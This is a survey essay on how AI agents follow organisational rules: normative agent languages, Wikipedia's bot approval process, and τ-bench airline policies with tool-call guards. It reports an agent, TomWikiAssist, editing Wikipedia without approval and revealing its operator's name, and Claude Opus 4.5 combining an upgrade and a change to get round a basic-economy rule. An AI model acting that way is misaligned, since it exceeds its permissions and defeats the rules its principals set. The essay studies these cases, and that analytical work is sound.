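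This reply works better for prohibitions than for obligations. An agent can always obey a prohibition by not acting, but it can't meet even a top-ranked obligation if there isn't enough time. The agent also recognises a breach only from the effects the programmer has listed. If the programmer doesn't list "discloses medical records" as an effect of the plan "send the file to the supplier", the agent won't apply the prohibition on disclosing them.

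A larger problem is that the organisation chooses the sanction, but the agent's programmer writes the ranking that decides how much it matters, and 2OPL gives the organisation no way to check that ranking. A company that writes its own agents can set the ranking itself. If it admits agents from outside, it needs something like a governor or a guard for rules it won't allow them to break even if they accept the sanction.

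The sanction may fall on someone who did not write the ranking. If a reviewer uses an N-2APL agent and the agent misses the deadline, the reviewer goes on the blacklist, even if a software company decided that blacklists were unimportant. Users could fairly be held responsible for the ranking's results only if they could see and change it.

People also obey rules for reasons other than avoiding sanctions. Winikoff and colleagues point out that people usually don't just compare the cost of a train ticket with that of a fine. They may like to feel that they are good citizens, or want to avoid the embarrassment of getting caught. In their own design, an agent weighs several such considerations. A ticket costs 1 unit, and the expected fine, allowing for the chance of not getting caught, is 1.5. An agent that values public services halves the cost of the ticket, because the money supports them,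 and buys one. An agent that resents paying for them doubles the cost to 2 and travels without a ticket.

This is closer to how people think, but the second agent is a reminder that an agent with values may have bad ones.

In N-2APL the sanction is part of the norm, so even a justified breach is sanctioned, and the reviewer with the family emergency goes on the blacklist along with the one who forgot. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) separates the sanction from the norm. In its language, breaking a norm triggers a sanction rule, which can have its own conditions. One sample rule fines an agent for missing a deadline unless the agent is in an emergency.

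With a rule like this, as in Slavkovik and colleagues' proposal, the agent doesn't have to choose between its family and its reputation. But the organisation has to verify that there was an emergency, because an agent that can declare its own emergencies will never pay a fine. Few conferences would ask a human reviewer for a doctor's note, but they might ask for one from a program that repeatedly reported sick children.

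### Trials in games

Nobody appears to have tried N-2APL in an office. In *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, Dybalova (2017) observed that there was much theory about agents that reason about norms but very few practical implementations. She added norms for groups, in which a team's obligation divides into separate obligations for its members. She tested them on mixed teams of people and agents playing Colored Trails, a computer game that researchers use to study how the two interact. She concluded that norms could coordinate such teams and vary how much freedom each member had.

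That is more relevant to cooperative work than a game between programs. But office staff often know neither the rules nor the penalties, whereas the players of a game know its rules and can see how many points they would lose by breaking one. Somebody who skips an approval may hear nothing for a year and then find that a colleague has stopped trusting her. It's hard to see what sanction a programmer would enter for that, or when it would apply.

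Other work has moved towards practical use but has not been used in an office. Yan and colleagues applied their language to a case study of a production automation system. Winikoff and colleagues made their method work with existing agent languages, so that a programmer can add a norm without rewriting the rest of the agent. Their example, however, is one traveller choosing how to get to work. They list a larger system as future work and suggest a simulation of the Covid crisis.

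## Wikipedia's rules for bots, from HagermanBot to TomWikiAssist

Researchers tried N-2APL only in games, but Wikipedia's volunteer editors have worked alongside programs for most of its history. These programs, called bots, make repetitive edits such as updating links and undoing vandalism. R. Stuart Geiger reported in "The Lives of Bots" (*Critical Point of View*, Institute of Network Cultures, 2011) that bots made about 16% of all edits to the English-language version. A bot's operator, the person who runs it, writes one interpretation of a rule into the code, and other editors decide whether the bot may run. A typical bot doesn't itself weigh the rule against the sanction for breaking it.

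### A bot that signed other people's comments

Wikipedia's editors discuss their work on talk pages. In 2006 these worked like articles, so anyone could change any part of them and the software did not label comments with their authors. A guideline therefore asked people to sign their comments. Typing four tildes inserted the writer's name and the time, but many people forgot or didn't bother. Readers could find the author in the page's history, but this was tedious, so a few volunteers added missing names by hand, sometimes days or weeks later. One of them, ZeroOne, did this for ten comments on 17 October 2006 and then suggested that a bot take over.

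An editor called Hagerman wrote such a program. On 1 December he asked permission from the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers who review proposed bots. One member asked for a demonstration and some technical details, and approved the bot about 24 hours later. Nobody else took part in the discussion. HagermanBot started just after midnight on 3 December, signed 790 comments that day and made about 5,000 edits over the next five days.

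Some editors disliked the bot even when it worked as intended. It signed comments instantly, which left no time to add a forgotten signature, and one editor found the resulting "unsigned" notice embarrassing. Others did not want a program editing the messages on their personal talk pages. An editor called Sensemaker signed his comments by typing "-Sensemaker" instead of four tildes. HagermanBot did not recognise this as a signature and added its notice anyway. After deleting most of a dozen notices within a few days, Sensemaker asked how to make it stop.

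Hagerman agreed within ten minutes to exclude Sensemaker, and changed the bot's code. He reversed the change when another editor pointed out that a typed name doesn't include the time, which readers need to follow a discussion. Sensemaker then took his case to the approvals group. Hagerman's supporters argued that editors had already agreed that people should sign, so anyone who wanted to stop the bot had to get the guideline changed. The critics replied that people had only occasionally corrected missing signatures, and that Hagerman needed a new agreement before he enforced the guideline on everyone.

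Rich Farmbrough, another editor, suggested a compromise on 6 December. He thought Hagerman had read the guideline correctly, and that anybody could add a missing name to someone else's comment. But he proposed a list of people whose comments the bot would leave alone, on the principle that bots should be "better behaved than people". Hagerman accepted this the next day.

### Applying a loosely kept norm every time

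The critics had a point, because enforcing a norm every time changes how it affects people, even if its wording stays the same. Suppose an editor signs 30 comments a month in his own way, and volunteers add the standard notice to one in ten. He deletes three notices a month, which probably doesn't bother him much. When a bot adds the notice every time, he has to delete 30 or give in.

The bot also removed the discretion that volunteers had used when they enforced the norm. A volunteer could see that "-Sensemaker" was a signature and leave the comment alone. HagermanBot applied a narrower test, which became the norm in practice because the bot reached every comment first. Geiger compares such bots with a speed bump, an example he takes from the sociologist Bruno Latour. A speed bump slows ambulances as well as reckless drivers, whereas a police officer can let an ambulance through.

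Before HagermanBot arrived, some editors considered signing comments essential and others considered it optional, and both could believe the guideline supported them. Enforcement was too patchy to prove either group wrong. The approvals group could not easily have discovered this disagreement by reading the guideline, and one reviewer working for a day was unlikely to find it elsewhere.

The opt-out list let some people leave their comments unsigned again. This satisfied those who merely found the bot annoying, but those who objected on principle wanted an opt-in list, so that the bot would sign only for people who had asked it to. The opt-out list let them exempt themselves, but the bot still signed for everyone else by default. When someone on the list left a comment unsigned, readers again had to search the page history or wait for a volunteer to add the signature.

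Farmbrough soon extended the idea to all bots by creating an invisible template called "nobots". Bots designed to look for the template do not edit pages that contain it. An editor can also allow particular bots by name. On 18 December Hagerman announced that HagermanBot obeyed the template. Another programmer published 75 lines of code for reading it, and others cut the code to four lines and translated it into five programming languages. Popular toolkits for writing bots eventually included the code, enabled by default.

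The people affected therefore set this rule themselves, using a template on their own pages that bots could read. Wikipedia's software did not stop bots that ignored the template. The approvals group pressed for compliance by refusing some bots that had no opt-out, and later by requiring one from every bot that delivered newsletters.

### Permission before acting

The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy sets out a more thorough approval procedure than the one Hagerman went through. An operator posts a request that states exactly what the bot will do and links to discussions in which editors agreed they wanted it done. Anyone can comment. A member of the approvals group then typically allows a short trial, during which the operator supervises the bot, reviews its edits and repairs any mistakes. Afterwards the group approves or declines the task. The group can skip the trial when a task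 is simple and uncontroversial.

A trial of a few days would probably have prompted Sensemaker's complaint. The policy also warns that agreement among a few people on a quiet page has often caused controversy later, and it encourages operators to announce their plans where affected editors will see them.

Each approval covers one task, so an operator with permission to remove deleted categories from articles needs further permission before the bot removes deleted files. An unsupervised bot normally may not correct spelling, because it would also change misspellings quoted on purpose. Editors can, however, accept a known error rate for urgent work such as undoing vandalism.

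Some of the policy's requirements concern what the program does, and others concern what its operator does:

| Subject | The program | Its operator |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Edits only while logged in to its own account | Names their own Wikipedia account on the bot's page |
| Task | Keeps to what the group approved | Applies again before adding a new task |
| Speed | Normally makes at most 20 edits a minute | Chooses a rate that lets people review the edits |
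| Communication | Leaves an informative summary with each edit | Answers questions promptly and civilly |
| Mistakes | Stops if somebody uses its stop button, where it has one | Repairs the damage |

An operator can code most of the items in the middle column. Those in the right-hand column require a person, and under the policy operators should not use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot. Other editors can switch some bots on or off, but the operators remain responsible for every edit their bots make.

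The approvals group can revoke permission for a task or attach conditions to it, but has no authority over operators. Complaints about an operator's behaviour go through the same dispute procedures as complaints about any other editor. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra technical powers, can block a bot that runs without approval or does more than its approval covers. Until an administrator blocks the bot, the software accepts its edits like anyone else's. Wikipedia therefore enforces the approval requirement and regiments it only after a breach, when a block prevents the account from making further edits.

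The procedure applies what Liu and Dix call a meta-norm. Their mail agent asked its own user to approve a rule, whereas Wikipedia's bot operators have to ask other editors.

### Whether the bots were fighting

"Even Good Bots Fight", a study in *PLoS ONE*, cast doubt on whether volunteers could keep bots under control in this way. It examined edits from 2001 to 2010 for reverts, in which one account undoes another's edit, and found many between bots. It concluded that even bots meant to be helpful could continually revert each other, partly because their operators had no formal way to coordinate. The press covered the findings widely.

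In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis with more data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They identified 6,522 bot accounts and found 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language versions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2016. These reverts made up 0.5% to 1% of bots' edits to articles.

Their main objection was that a revert is not always a fight. Software detects a revert by checking whether an edit returns a page to exactly the text of an earlier version. Suppose one bot adds a link from the English article on Japan to the French one, and another bot later removes it. If nothing else on the page has changed in between, the software counts the removal as a revert, whatever the reason for it.

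In March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in about 20 days. Nearly all were links of this kind, which a new central database, Wikidata, had made unnecessary. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, had asked the approvals group for permission in February, and its members had discussed and approved the task within two days. He also got approval from other language versions and kept a public page showing where the bot would run next. The *PLoS ONE* data ended too early to include Addbot, but the study's method would have counted each of these removals as conflict.

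Geiger and Halfaker then looked at two measures that could distinguish conflict between bots from routine maintenance. The first was the time between an edit and its revert. Bots in conflict would usually revert each other quickly, but the median delay in articles was 62 days, and 138 in English. The second was whether the first bot reverted back. In English articles, 228,198 of 244,793 reverts, or 93.2%, were the only revert between those two bots on that page.

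Neither measure is conclusive alone. A bot that runs once a month could be in a very slow edit war, and the remaining 6.8% included some real edit wars. Geiger and Halfaker accepted that no general formula could distinguish conflict from maintenance using only edit records, so they also read discussions and spoke to people involved. They sorted the reverts by the explanations bots left with their edits and checked samples of each kind by hand. Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, and so had some interest in a favourable answer, but he and Geiger published their data and code for others to check.

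*Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a smaller study by Newcomb and Mangane, examined four bots in context and found malfunctions but no conflict. The evidence suggests that the approval system did fairly well at keeping bots from working against each other. It is less informative about disputes between people over what bots should do. For example, a count of bots reverting each other would have missed the argument over HagermanBot, which lasted for weeks.

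### An agent without approval

In early March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist was writing articles on English Wikipedia without approval, mainly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. The account belonged to an AI agent that used Claude, Anthropic's language model, and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without a person directing each step. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, a detailed report in a newsletter about Wikipedia, dates the start of the editing to the first week of March, although the agent's own blog mentioned weeks of editing. The newsletter mentions several new articles but gives no edit total.

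Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style as machine-written and flagged it on 6 March. According to the news site ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre contacted the account, and the agent immediately replied that it was an AI. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account under the rule against unapproved bots. The agent had also stated on its user page that an AI operated the account and that it would "take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its additions.

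The bot policy places that responsibility on an operator whom other editors can identify and question, not on the program. It requires only the operator's Wikipedia account, so he could have complied under a pseudonym. But when Lebleu asked less than a week later what the agent had been for, it gave a long answer that included the full name of the man it said was running it. Wikipedia has a strict rule against revealing editors' real identities, and The Wikipedian points out that it is unclear who would be responsible if an agent broke that rule or gave a false name.

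A blocked account can normally still edit its own talk page. The agent used this access to complain that an editor had called it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and that requests for its operator's identity were an attack on a private individual. It cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and asked uninvolved editors to submit the complaint to a noticeboard it could no longer edit. It then lost access to its talk page too. The agent could apparently find rules that supported its case, but it had written articles without the required approval.

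The agent continued to complain elsewhere, much as another agent did in a dispute with the maintainers of matplotlib, a software project. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that in a blog post of 12 March, the Wikipedia agent called the block itself "Fair" because it had not applied for approval. It objected mainly to the questions that followed. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* includes another passage, in which the agent complained that editors had asked whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own subjects. The agent also posted about the incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

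### The operator's account

The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial modelling company. He told 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that Jacobs told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. By its own account, the agent then picked the articles and made the changes without anyone's approval.

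Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' efforts to find out who was running the agent. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the blog posts are poor evidence that an agent will respond to a block by starting a public campaign on its own initiative. His remark doesn't establish who thought of the earlier complaint on the talk page.

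His case against the ban rests mainly on the quality of the work. The agent's blog described the edits as accurate and properly sourced, and The Wikipedian called the article on Long Bets competent, though not good enough to pass an expert's inspection. But a bot needs approval however good its edits are. The bot policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence, which even a good driver needs. The editors also had reason to ask about the operator, since the policy requires every bot to have one who will answer for it and clean up after it.

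The block probably mattered less to Jacobs than it would have to Hagerman, an established editor who wanted his bot to keep running and who answered Sensemaker within minutes. When an operator has no standing of his own in a project, a block takes away an account he can replace quite easily. Advance approval lets the group find out who the operator is before anything goes wrong, but only if the operator applies.

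### The guideline of March 2026

When Lebleu blocked the account, English Wikipedia already had a short guideline on writing articles with large language models, adopted on 24 November 2025 according to the blogger Willison (2025). An earlier version of the guideline told editors not to use these models to generate new articles "from scratch". The agent's new articles went against this rule, but its changes to existing articles did not, at least on a literal reading.

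On 20 March 2026, two weeks after volunteers flagged TomWikiAssist, editors adopted a stricter version that Lebleu had proposed. It prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors can still use a model to suggest corrections to their own writing or to help with translation, if a person reviews the result. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to 'generate or rewrite' articles* (2026) describes a shift in editors' mood from cautious optimism to worry.

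Reports of the decision differ slightly. Library Learning Space (2026) gives a vote of 40 to 2, while Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Both can be true, since 42 people may have stated a position. Wikipedia's editors decide such questions by consensus, so the strength of the arguments is supposed to matter as well as the number of votes. Several news reports called the result a policy, but Adair and the Wikimedia Foundation described it as a guideline.

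Lebleu told Adair that the guideline was a response to agents as well as to people using chatbots, because an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". However, the guideline's wording covers only text, so an agent that repairs broken links and writes no prose is subject to the bot policy but not to the guideline. The 2024 version of the bot policy has no separate rule for language-model agents, but its definition of a bot covers them because it includes any editing program that needs no further human decisions after launch.

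Together, the two rules leave an agent little room to write articles. A bot must comply with Wikipedia's guidelines to be approved, and by June 2026 Wikipedia's essay on large language models described the guideline on article writing as a "near-blanket ban". An agent could still be approved for a narrow maintenance task if its operator applied and the trial went well.

Editors had been debating since mid-February whether these rules would work against agents. By the time The Wikipedian described the discussion, it had drawn more than 140 comments. Some thought the existing rule on "bot-like editing", which covers careless editing at high speed or in large quantities, was enough. Others pointed out that an agent can edit as slowly as a person. One participant thought it made no practical difference whether an account was an agent or a human pretending to be one, because editors would have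 to respond the same way.

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had ignored their warnings and used residential proxies, which make internet traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. An administrator could still block the account once editors had noticed it. But editors had noticed TomWikiAssist by its prose style, and an agent that writes more like a person, edits at a normal pace and never says it is an agent would be much harder to detect.

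## An airline's written policy given to language-model agents

On Wikipedia, a bot's operator decides what a guideline means and writes that interpretation into the code. A company that uses a language model as an agent can instead paste its policy, in ordinary English, into the system prompt, which the model receives before the customer's first message. The model then interprets the rules anew in each conversation. The company doesn't have to choose a number for a phrase like "unduly large", but no one has checked the model's interpretation beforehand.

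The company also gives the model a list of tools. To cancel a booking, the model writes the name of the cancellation tool and the details the tool needs, such as the reservation number. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text. Unless the software also checks the request against the policy, the decision to allow the cancellation depends on how the model interprets the policy.

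### A simulated airline

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how well agents work under such a policy. "Tau" is short for "tool-agent-user". One half of the test simulates an online shop and the other an airline, whose database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The airline's agent has 13 tools, of which six change the database and most of the others look up information.

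The airline's policy is about a thousand words long. Some of its rules are easy to guess, such as the one requiring the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Others are arbitrary, such as the one allowing silver members two free checked bags in economy but regular members only one.

The airline's software regiments a few of the rules. If the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the tools accept any change or cancellation, including those the policy forbids, and the policy requires the agent to check these rules itself. Yao and colleagues compare this with the freedom human staff have.

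A second language model plays the customer. It receives a description of the customer and what they want, which the agent can't see and has to find out by asking. In one of the shop tasks, the customer is in debt, sad and "very brief", and wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The researchers rewrote each description until they were confident that only one final state of the database would satisfy both the customer and the policy.

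When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with that expected state. It also checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task required, such as the amount of a refund. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

This check is quick and needs no human judge, but it covers only the outcome. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass without getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires. An agent can also fail after doing something that the policy allows but the researchers did not foresee.

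In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 35.2% of the airline tasks and 61.2% of the shop tasks. Claude 3 Opus completed 34.7% of the airline tasks, and GPT-3.5 completed 10.8%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the researchers also reran the tasks without the policy in the prompt, and those results are still informative. GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% for the airline, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% for the shop, where the rules are closer to common sense. GPT-3.5 did hardly any worse without the airline's policy, so it probably made little use of it.

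A company therefore can't conclude from a good score that its agent follows the policy. The agent may be doing what most shops do, and would then go wrong wherever this shop's rules are unusual. A failed task doesn't necessarily mean that the agent broke a rule. The researchers examined 36 failures in the shop, and about a quarter came from misunderstanding a rule. In more than half, the agent entered wrong details or gave them to the customer, and in most of the rest it left part of the request undone.

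### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task. If the agent makes *n* attempts and *c* of them succeed, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. The formula gives the share of all groups of *k* attempts that contain no failure, and the published score is the average of this share over all tasks.

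Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 out of 8 attempts. For *k* = 1, the estimate is 6/8, or 0.75. For *k* = 4, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four attempts contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or 0.21. For *k* = 8, the estimate is zero because two attempts failed.

Simply raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32, but with so few attempts that method overestimates on average, because a lucky run raises the result by more than an equally unlucky run lowers it.

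An airline has good reason to care more about the pass^4 of 0.21 than the success rate of 0.75. Suppose two agents each succeed 75% of the time. One always succeeds at three-quarters of the tasks and always fails at the rest, so its pass^4 is also 0.75. The airline can identify the requests it fails and send them to human staff. The other succeeds six times out of eight at every task, so its pass^4 is 0.21. This agent can fail at any kind of request, and two customers with the same ticket and problem may get different answers.

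Customers can also ask again. If the second agent should refuse a change and fails only by granting it, a customer who calls four times has about a 79% chance of getting the change at least once. Human teams have this problem too, but their members can note on the booking that a colleague has already refused.

GPT-4o was more like the second agent than the first. It completed more than 60% of the shop tasks on average, but had less than a 25% chance of completing the same task eight times in a row.

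### Later versions and scores

A successor, τ²-bench, kept both businesses and added a telecoms company. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer in the telecoms part also has tools, as in technical support, where the caller has to carry out some of the steps.

Scores have risen considerably since 2024. On the original airline tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 54.0% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 30.0% for GPT-5 at a medium setting. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a continuously updated table from a company that routes users' requests to many models, shows GPT-5.1 leading the airline tasks in 2026 with 80.0%. *PolicyGuard* reports results on the τ²-bench airline tasks using the stricter pass^4 measure, with 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 46% for GPT 5.4. For τ³-bench, LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* listed a top score of 72.9% in June 2026, but only four models had scores, all supplied by their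 own developers.

These figures can't be compared to show a trend, because the testers used different versions of the tasks and different software around the models. None of them covers the companies' newest models. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, from Princeton's HAL, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions in the policy. An agent that follows the policy correctly will fail a task with a wrong answer key, so a low score may partly reflect faults in the test. HAL, which runs the leaderboard, now recommends a reduced set of 26 tasks.

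### An upgrade that made a forbidden change possible

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* described a failed task that became better known than most of the successes. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to move his flight by two days. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark expects the agent to refuse.

The model read on and found that all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin, and that customers in higher cabins can change their flights. It therefore planned to upgrade the customer to economy or business, charge him the difference, and then move the flight. In its reasoning it called this "a legitimate path within the policy". The benchmark scored the task as a failure because the final database did not match the expected one.

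Anthropic's announcement presents the case as creative problem-solving and calls the solution legitimate, but adds that in other contexts, clever ways around intended limits could count as reward hacking, which means satisfying the wording of an objective in a way its designers did not intend. The system card, a technical report published with the model, lists the same behaviour under "Policy loophole discovery in agentic tasks". It also describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one instead of changing it.

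The card also mentions that, in the upgrade case, the model can move the customer back to the cheaper cabin after changing the flight. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the card suggests that empathy for customers in difficulty drove the behaviour.

### The case for service and the case for evasion

A good human agent might well have made the same suggestion. The customer gets the flight he needs, the airline sells an upgrade, and the policy allows each step. Nobody has deceived anyone, since the customer knows what he is paying for and the airline's records show both changes. TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) takes this view, calling the upgrade a legitimate loophole and the kind of problem-solving that businesses look for.

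Yao and colleagues' own paper gives this reading some support. In their main illustration of the airline test, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, and the agent is supposed to refuse and propose cancelling and rebooking instead. So the test's designers did not think a refusal had to end the conversation, and they recommended a workaround very like the one that Anthropic's system card later listed as a loophole.

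The opposing argument is that the agent has given away flexibility that the airline was trying to sell. Airlines typically sell inflexible tickets cheaply so that people who may need to change will pay more for a flexible one. Suppose basic economy costs $120 and economy costs $180, and 100 passengers want to be able to change, though only 10 will turn out to need it. If they all buy economy, the airline takes $18,000. If they learn that they can buy basic economy and upgrade only when their plans change, it takes 90 × $120 + 10 × $180 = $12,600. The upgrade fees recover only a small part of the loss.

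The version in which the passenger downgrades afterwards is harder to defend. If the airline refunds the $60 when he returns to basic economy, he has changed an unchangeable ticket for free, and the prohibition has no effect on anyone who knows the trick. It is very unlikely that an airline would intend that result.

Commenting on the case, thezvi asks to whom such behaviour is aligned, since the agent acts for the airline but spends the whole conversation with the customer. Sympathy for the customer also creates unfairness that isn't visible in a single case. If the agent looks for a way around the rule only when a customer tells a sad story, a passenger who makes the same request politely and briefly will be refused. Liu and Dix's bank manager was unfair in the same way when she waived fees for her friends.

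### What the wording can settle

The 2024 policy allows each step on its own, but it is unclear whether the agent may combine them. At least three phrases in the policy can be read in more than one way.

The policy states that basic economy flights cannot be modified. "Basic economy" could refer to the customer's current cabin or to the ticket he originally bought, and upgrading removes the restriction only if it refers to the current cabin.

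The policy also states that all reservations "can change cabin without changing the flights". This may just mean that customers can keep their flights when they upgrade, or it may limit cabin changes to customers who are keeping their flights. On the second reading, a customer who upgrades in order to change his flight does not qualify, though the policy doesn't specify how long he would have to wait before changing it.

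A third sentence bars the agent from providing "procedures not provided by the user or available tools". Taken literally, this would forbid the agent to suggest the upgrade or even to explain the airline's own cancellation rules, which come from the policy and not from the user or a tool. The literal reading therefore can't be right, and the agent has to guess what the writers meant.

The section on compensation provides a better clue. It forbids agents to offer a voucher unless the customer complains and asks for one. The writers evidently knew how to bar an agent from volunteering something, but they included no such rule about upgrades. This favours the service reading, though only slightly, because they may never have thought of the combination.

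An employee of a real airline could ask a supervisor what the rule is for. This airline is fictional, so the only evidence of its intentions is the answer key, in which the correct response is to refuse. That evidence isn't decisive, because many of the original answer keys and task descriptions are faulty. Under the policy, the agent may also transfer a customer to a human only if it cannot handle the request itself, so an agent that has found a possible solution has no way to ask whether it is acceptable.

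Under this text, upgrading a customer who then stays in the higher cabin seems acceptable, but upgrading him with the intention of reversing it looks like evasion. An airline shouldn't leave either case to the model's judgement. It could settle the matter with one sentence, such as "A ticket sold as basic economy remains unchangeable after an upgrade" or "Customers may upgrade in order to change their flights", but it would have to anticipate the case first.

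### From a sentence to a guard

A company that doesn't want to rely on the model to interpret its policy can translate the policy into guards on the agent's tool calls. Programmers used to do this by hand. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM Research had language models do most of the translation, using the τ-bench airline.

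The ToolGuard method first has a model read the policy and attach each rule to the tool it restricts. The model splits complicated rules into parts and writes examples of requests that comply and requests that don't. A person can review the result. Another model then turns the examples into tests and writes a short program for each rule, revising it until it passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts.

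The rule on cancellations shows what this involves. Put together from the policy's various sentences, it comes to roughly this:

allow *cancel* only if
(the customer booked less than 24 hours ago, OR the airline cancelled the flight, OR the cabin is business, OR the customer has insurance AND the reason is one that it covers)
AND the customer has not flown any part of the trip
AND the customer has confirmed the cancellation

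Suppose a passenger booked an economy ticket three days ago, bought insurance, and now wants to cancel because a conference has moved. The guard looks up the booking time, the cabin and the flight's status, and finds that none of the first three conditions holds. Her insurance does not apply because it covers only health and weather. The guard blocks the cancellation and returns an explanation to the agent, which has to revise its plan.

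Both stages of the translation produced errors. The best model at matching rules to tools, GPT-4o, missed about a quarter of the relevant passages. When the researchers added unrelated retail policies to the document, its combined accuracy score fell from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.71, depending on which text came first. This is a significant weakness because real company policies are usually longer than a thousand words and contain a lot that is irrelevant to any given tool. The guards that GPT-4.1 wrote from the automatic matching passed an average of 75% of the researchers' hand-written tests.

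Even so, the guards helped when Zwerdling and colleagues tested them on the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, with ten attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 45% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks in which the agent succeeded on all ten attempts rose from 5 to 11. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised that number only to 6, which suggests that reminding an agent of the policy is less effective than checking its actions.

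### Legitimate requests that the guards blocked

All 22 of those tasks involve a forbidden request, so a guard that blocks too much would lose little there. *PolicyGuard* tested ToolGuard's guards on the full set of 50 tasks, 26 of which require the agent to change the database. It compared them with its own method, in which a second language model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist before it allows a call. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 50, that agents completed correctly in all four attempts:

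| Agent's model | No guard | ToolGuard | Second model as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 22 | 30 |

ToolGuard helped the weakest agent but made the other two worse. With ToolGuard, the Sonnet 4.6 agent correctly refused 24 forbidden requests, up from 23, but reliably completed only 5 legitimate changes, down from 13.

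The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ToolGuard. *PolicyGuard* says ToolGuard's guards cannot read the conversation, but Zwerdling and colleagues list it among the guards' inputs, and *PolicyGuide* (2026), a later paper that proposes a rival method, also says ToolGuard can use it. The published code may differ from the design. The *PolicyGuard* researchers were also testing their own method, and the gain for Sonnet 4.6 was three tasks. Their statistical tests support an improvement across the three models together, but not for every model separately.

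Guards are attractive partly because a program gives the same answer every time. Using a second model as the checker loses this consistency, because the model interprets the policy again at each call, as the agent does. The second model is still useful because it has only one question to answer and does not also have to serve the customer.

### Rules written by hand

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, took a different route and designed a small language in which people write such rules directly. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response, much like Liu and Dix's "whenever, if, then". Their example concerns an assistant that can send money:

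- trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer
- check: the recipient is not a family member
- enforce: ask the user to confirm

If the user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, the transfer goes through if Bob is her son, but the agent has to ask her first if he is a new colleague. A rule can also stop the agent, make it run a fixed action, or have the model reconsider its plan. The company can therefore choose a milder response than refusal where a rule is likely to apply to harmless requests.

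The rule is easy to read because the hard part, deciding whether a recipient is family, is in a separate function that someone has to write. A function that compares first names would confuse the two Bobs.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on agents that write code, control a simulated household robot or drive a car, so their results bear on office rules only indirectly. Hand-written rules stopped the robot from carrying out any of the dangerous instructions in ten categories. It had carried out 79% of those in the worst category, which involved breaking or dropping things, when it had no rules. The share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules for code flagged 333 programs, and the researchers let 58 of these run after inspecting them, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

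They also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. For the robot, 96% of the actions o1's rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71% of dangerous actions. A company that used such rules without reviewing them would get few false alarms but would miss many dangerous actions.

### Rules that resist translation

Some rules in the airline's policy translate into a condition on a tool call almost word for word, and others hardly translate at all:

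| Rule | What the guard has to know | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A reservation can have at most five passengers | The number of passengers in the tool call | None |
| The customer must explicitly confirm a change | The conversation | "Go on, then" is a yes, but "Yes, but what would it cost?" isn't |
| Offer compensation only if the customer complains and asks for it | The conversation | The guard can block the voucher, but the agent may already have promised it |
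| Give no subjective recommendations | Every message the agent sends | No tool call takes place |
| Transfer the customer if the agent cannot help | What the agent ought to have done | The breach consists of not calling a tool |

*PolicyGuard* estimates that about two-thirds of the airline's requirements concern the course of the conversation, such as confirmations and the order of steps. When the researchers hid the conversation from the checking model, it approved no changes in 104 attempts at tasks that required one, because it could not tell whether a change was proper without seeing the customer's "yes".

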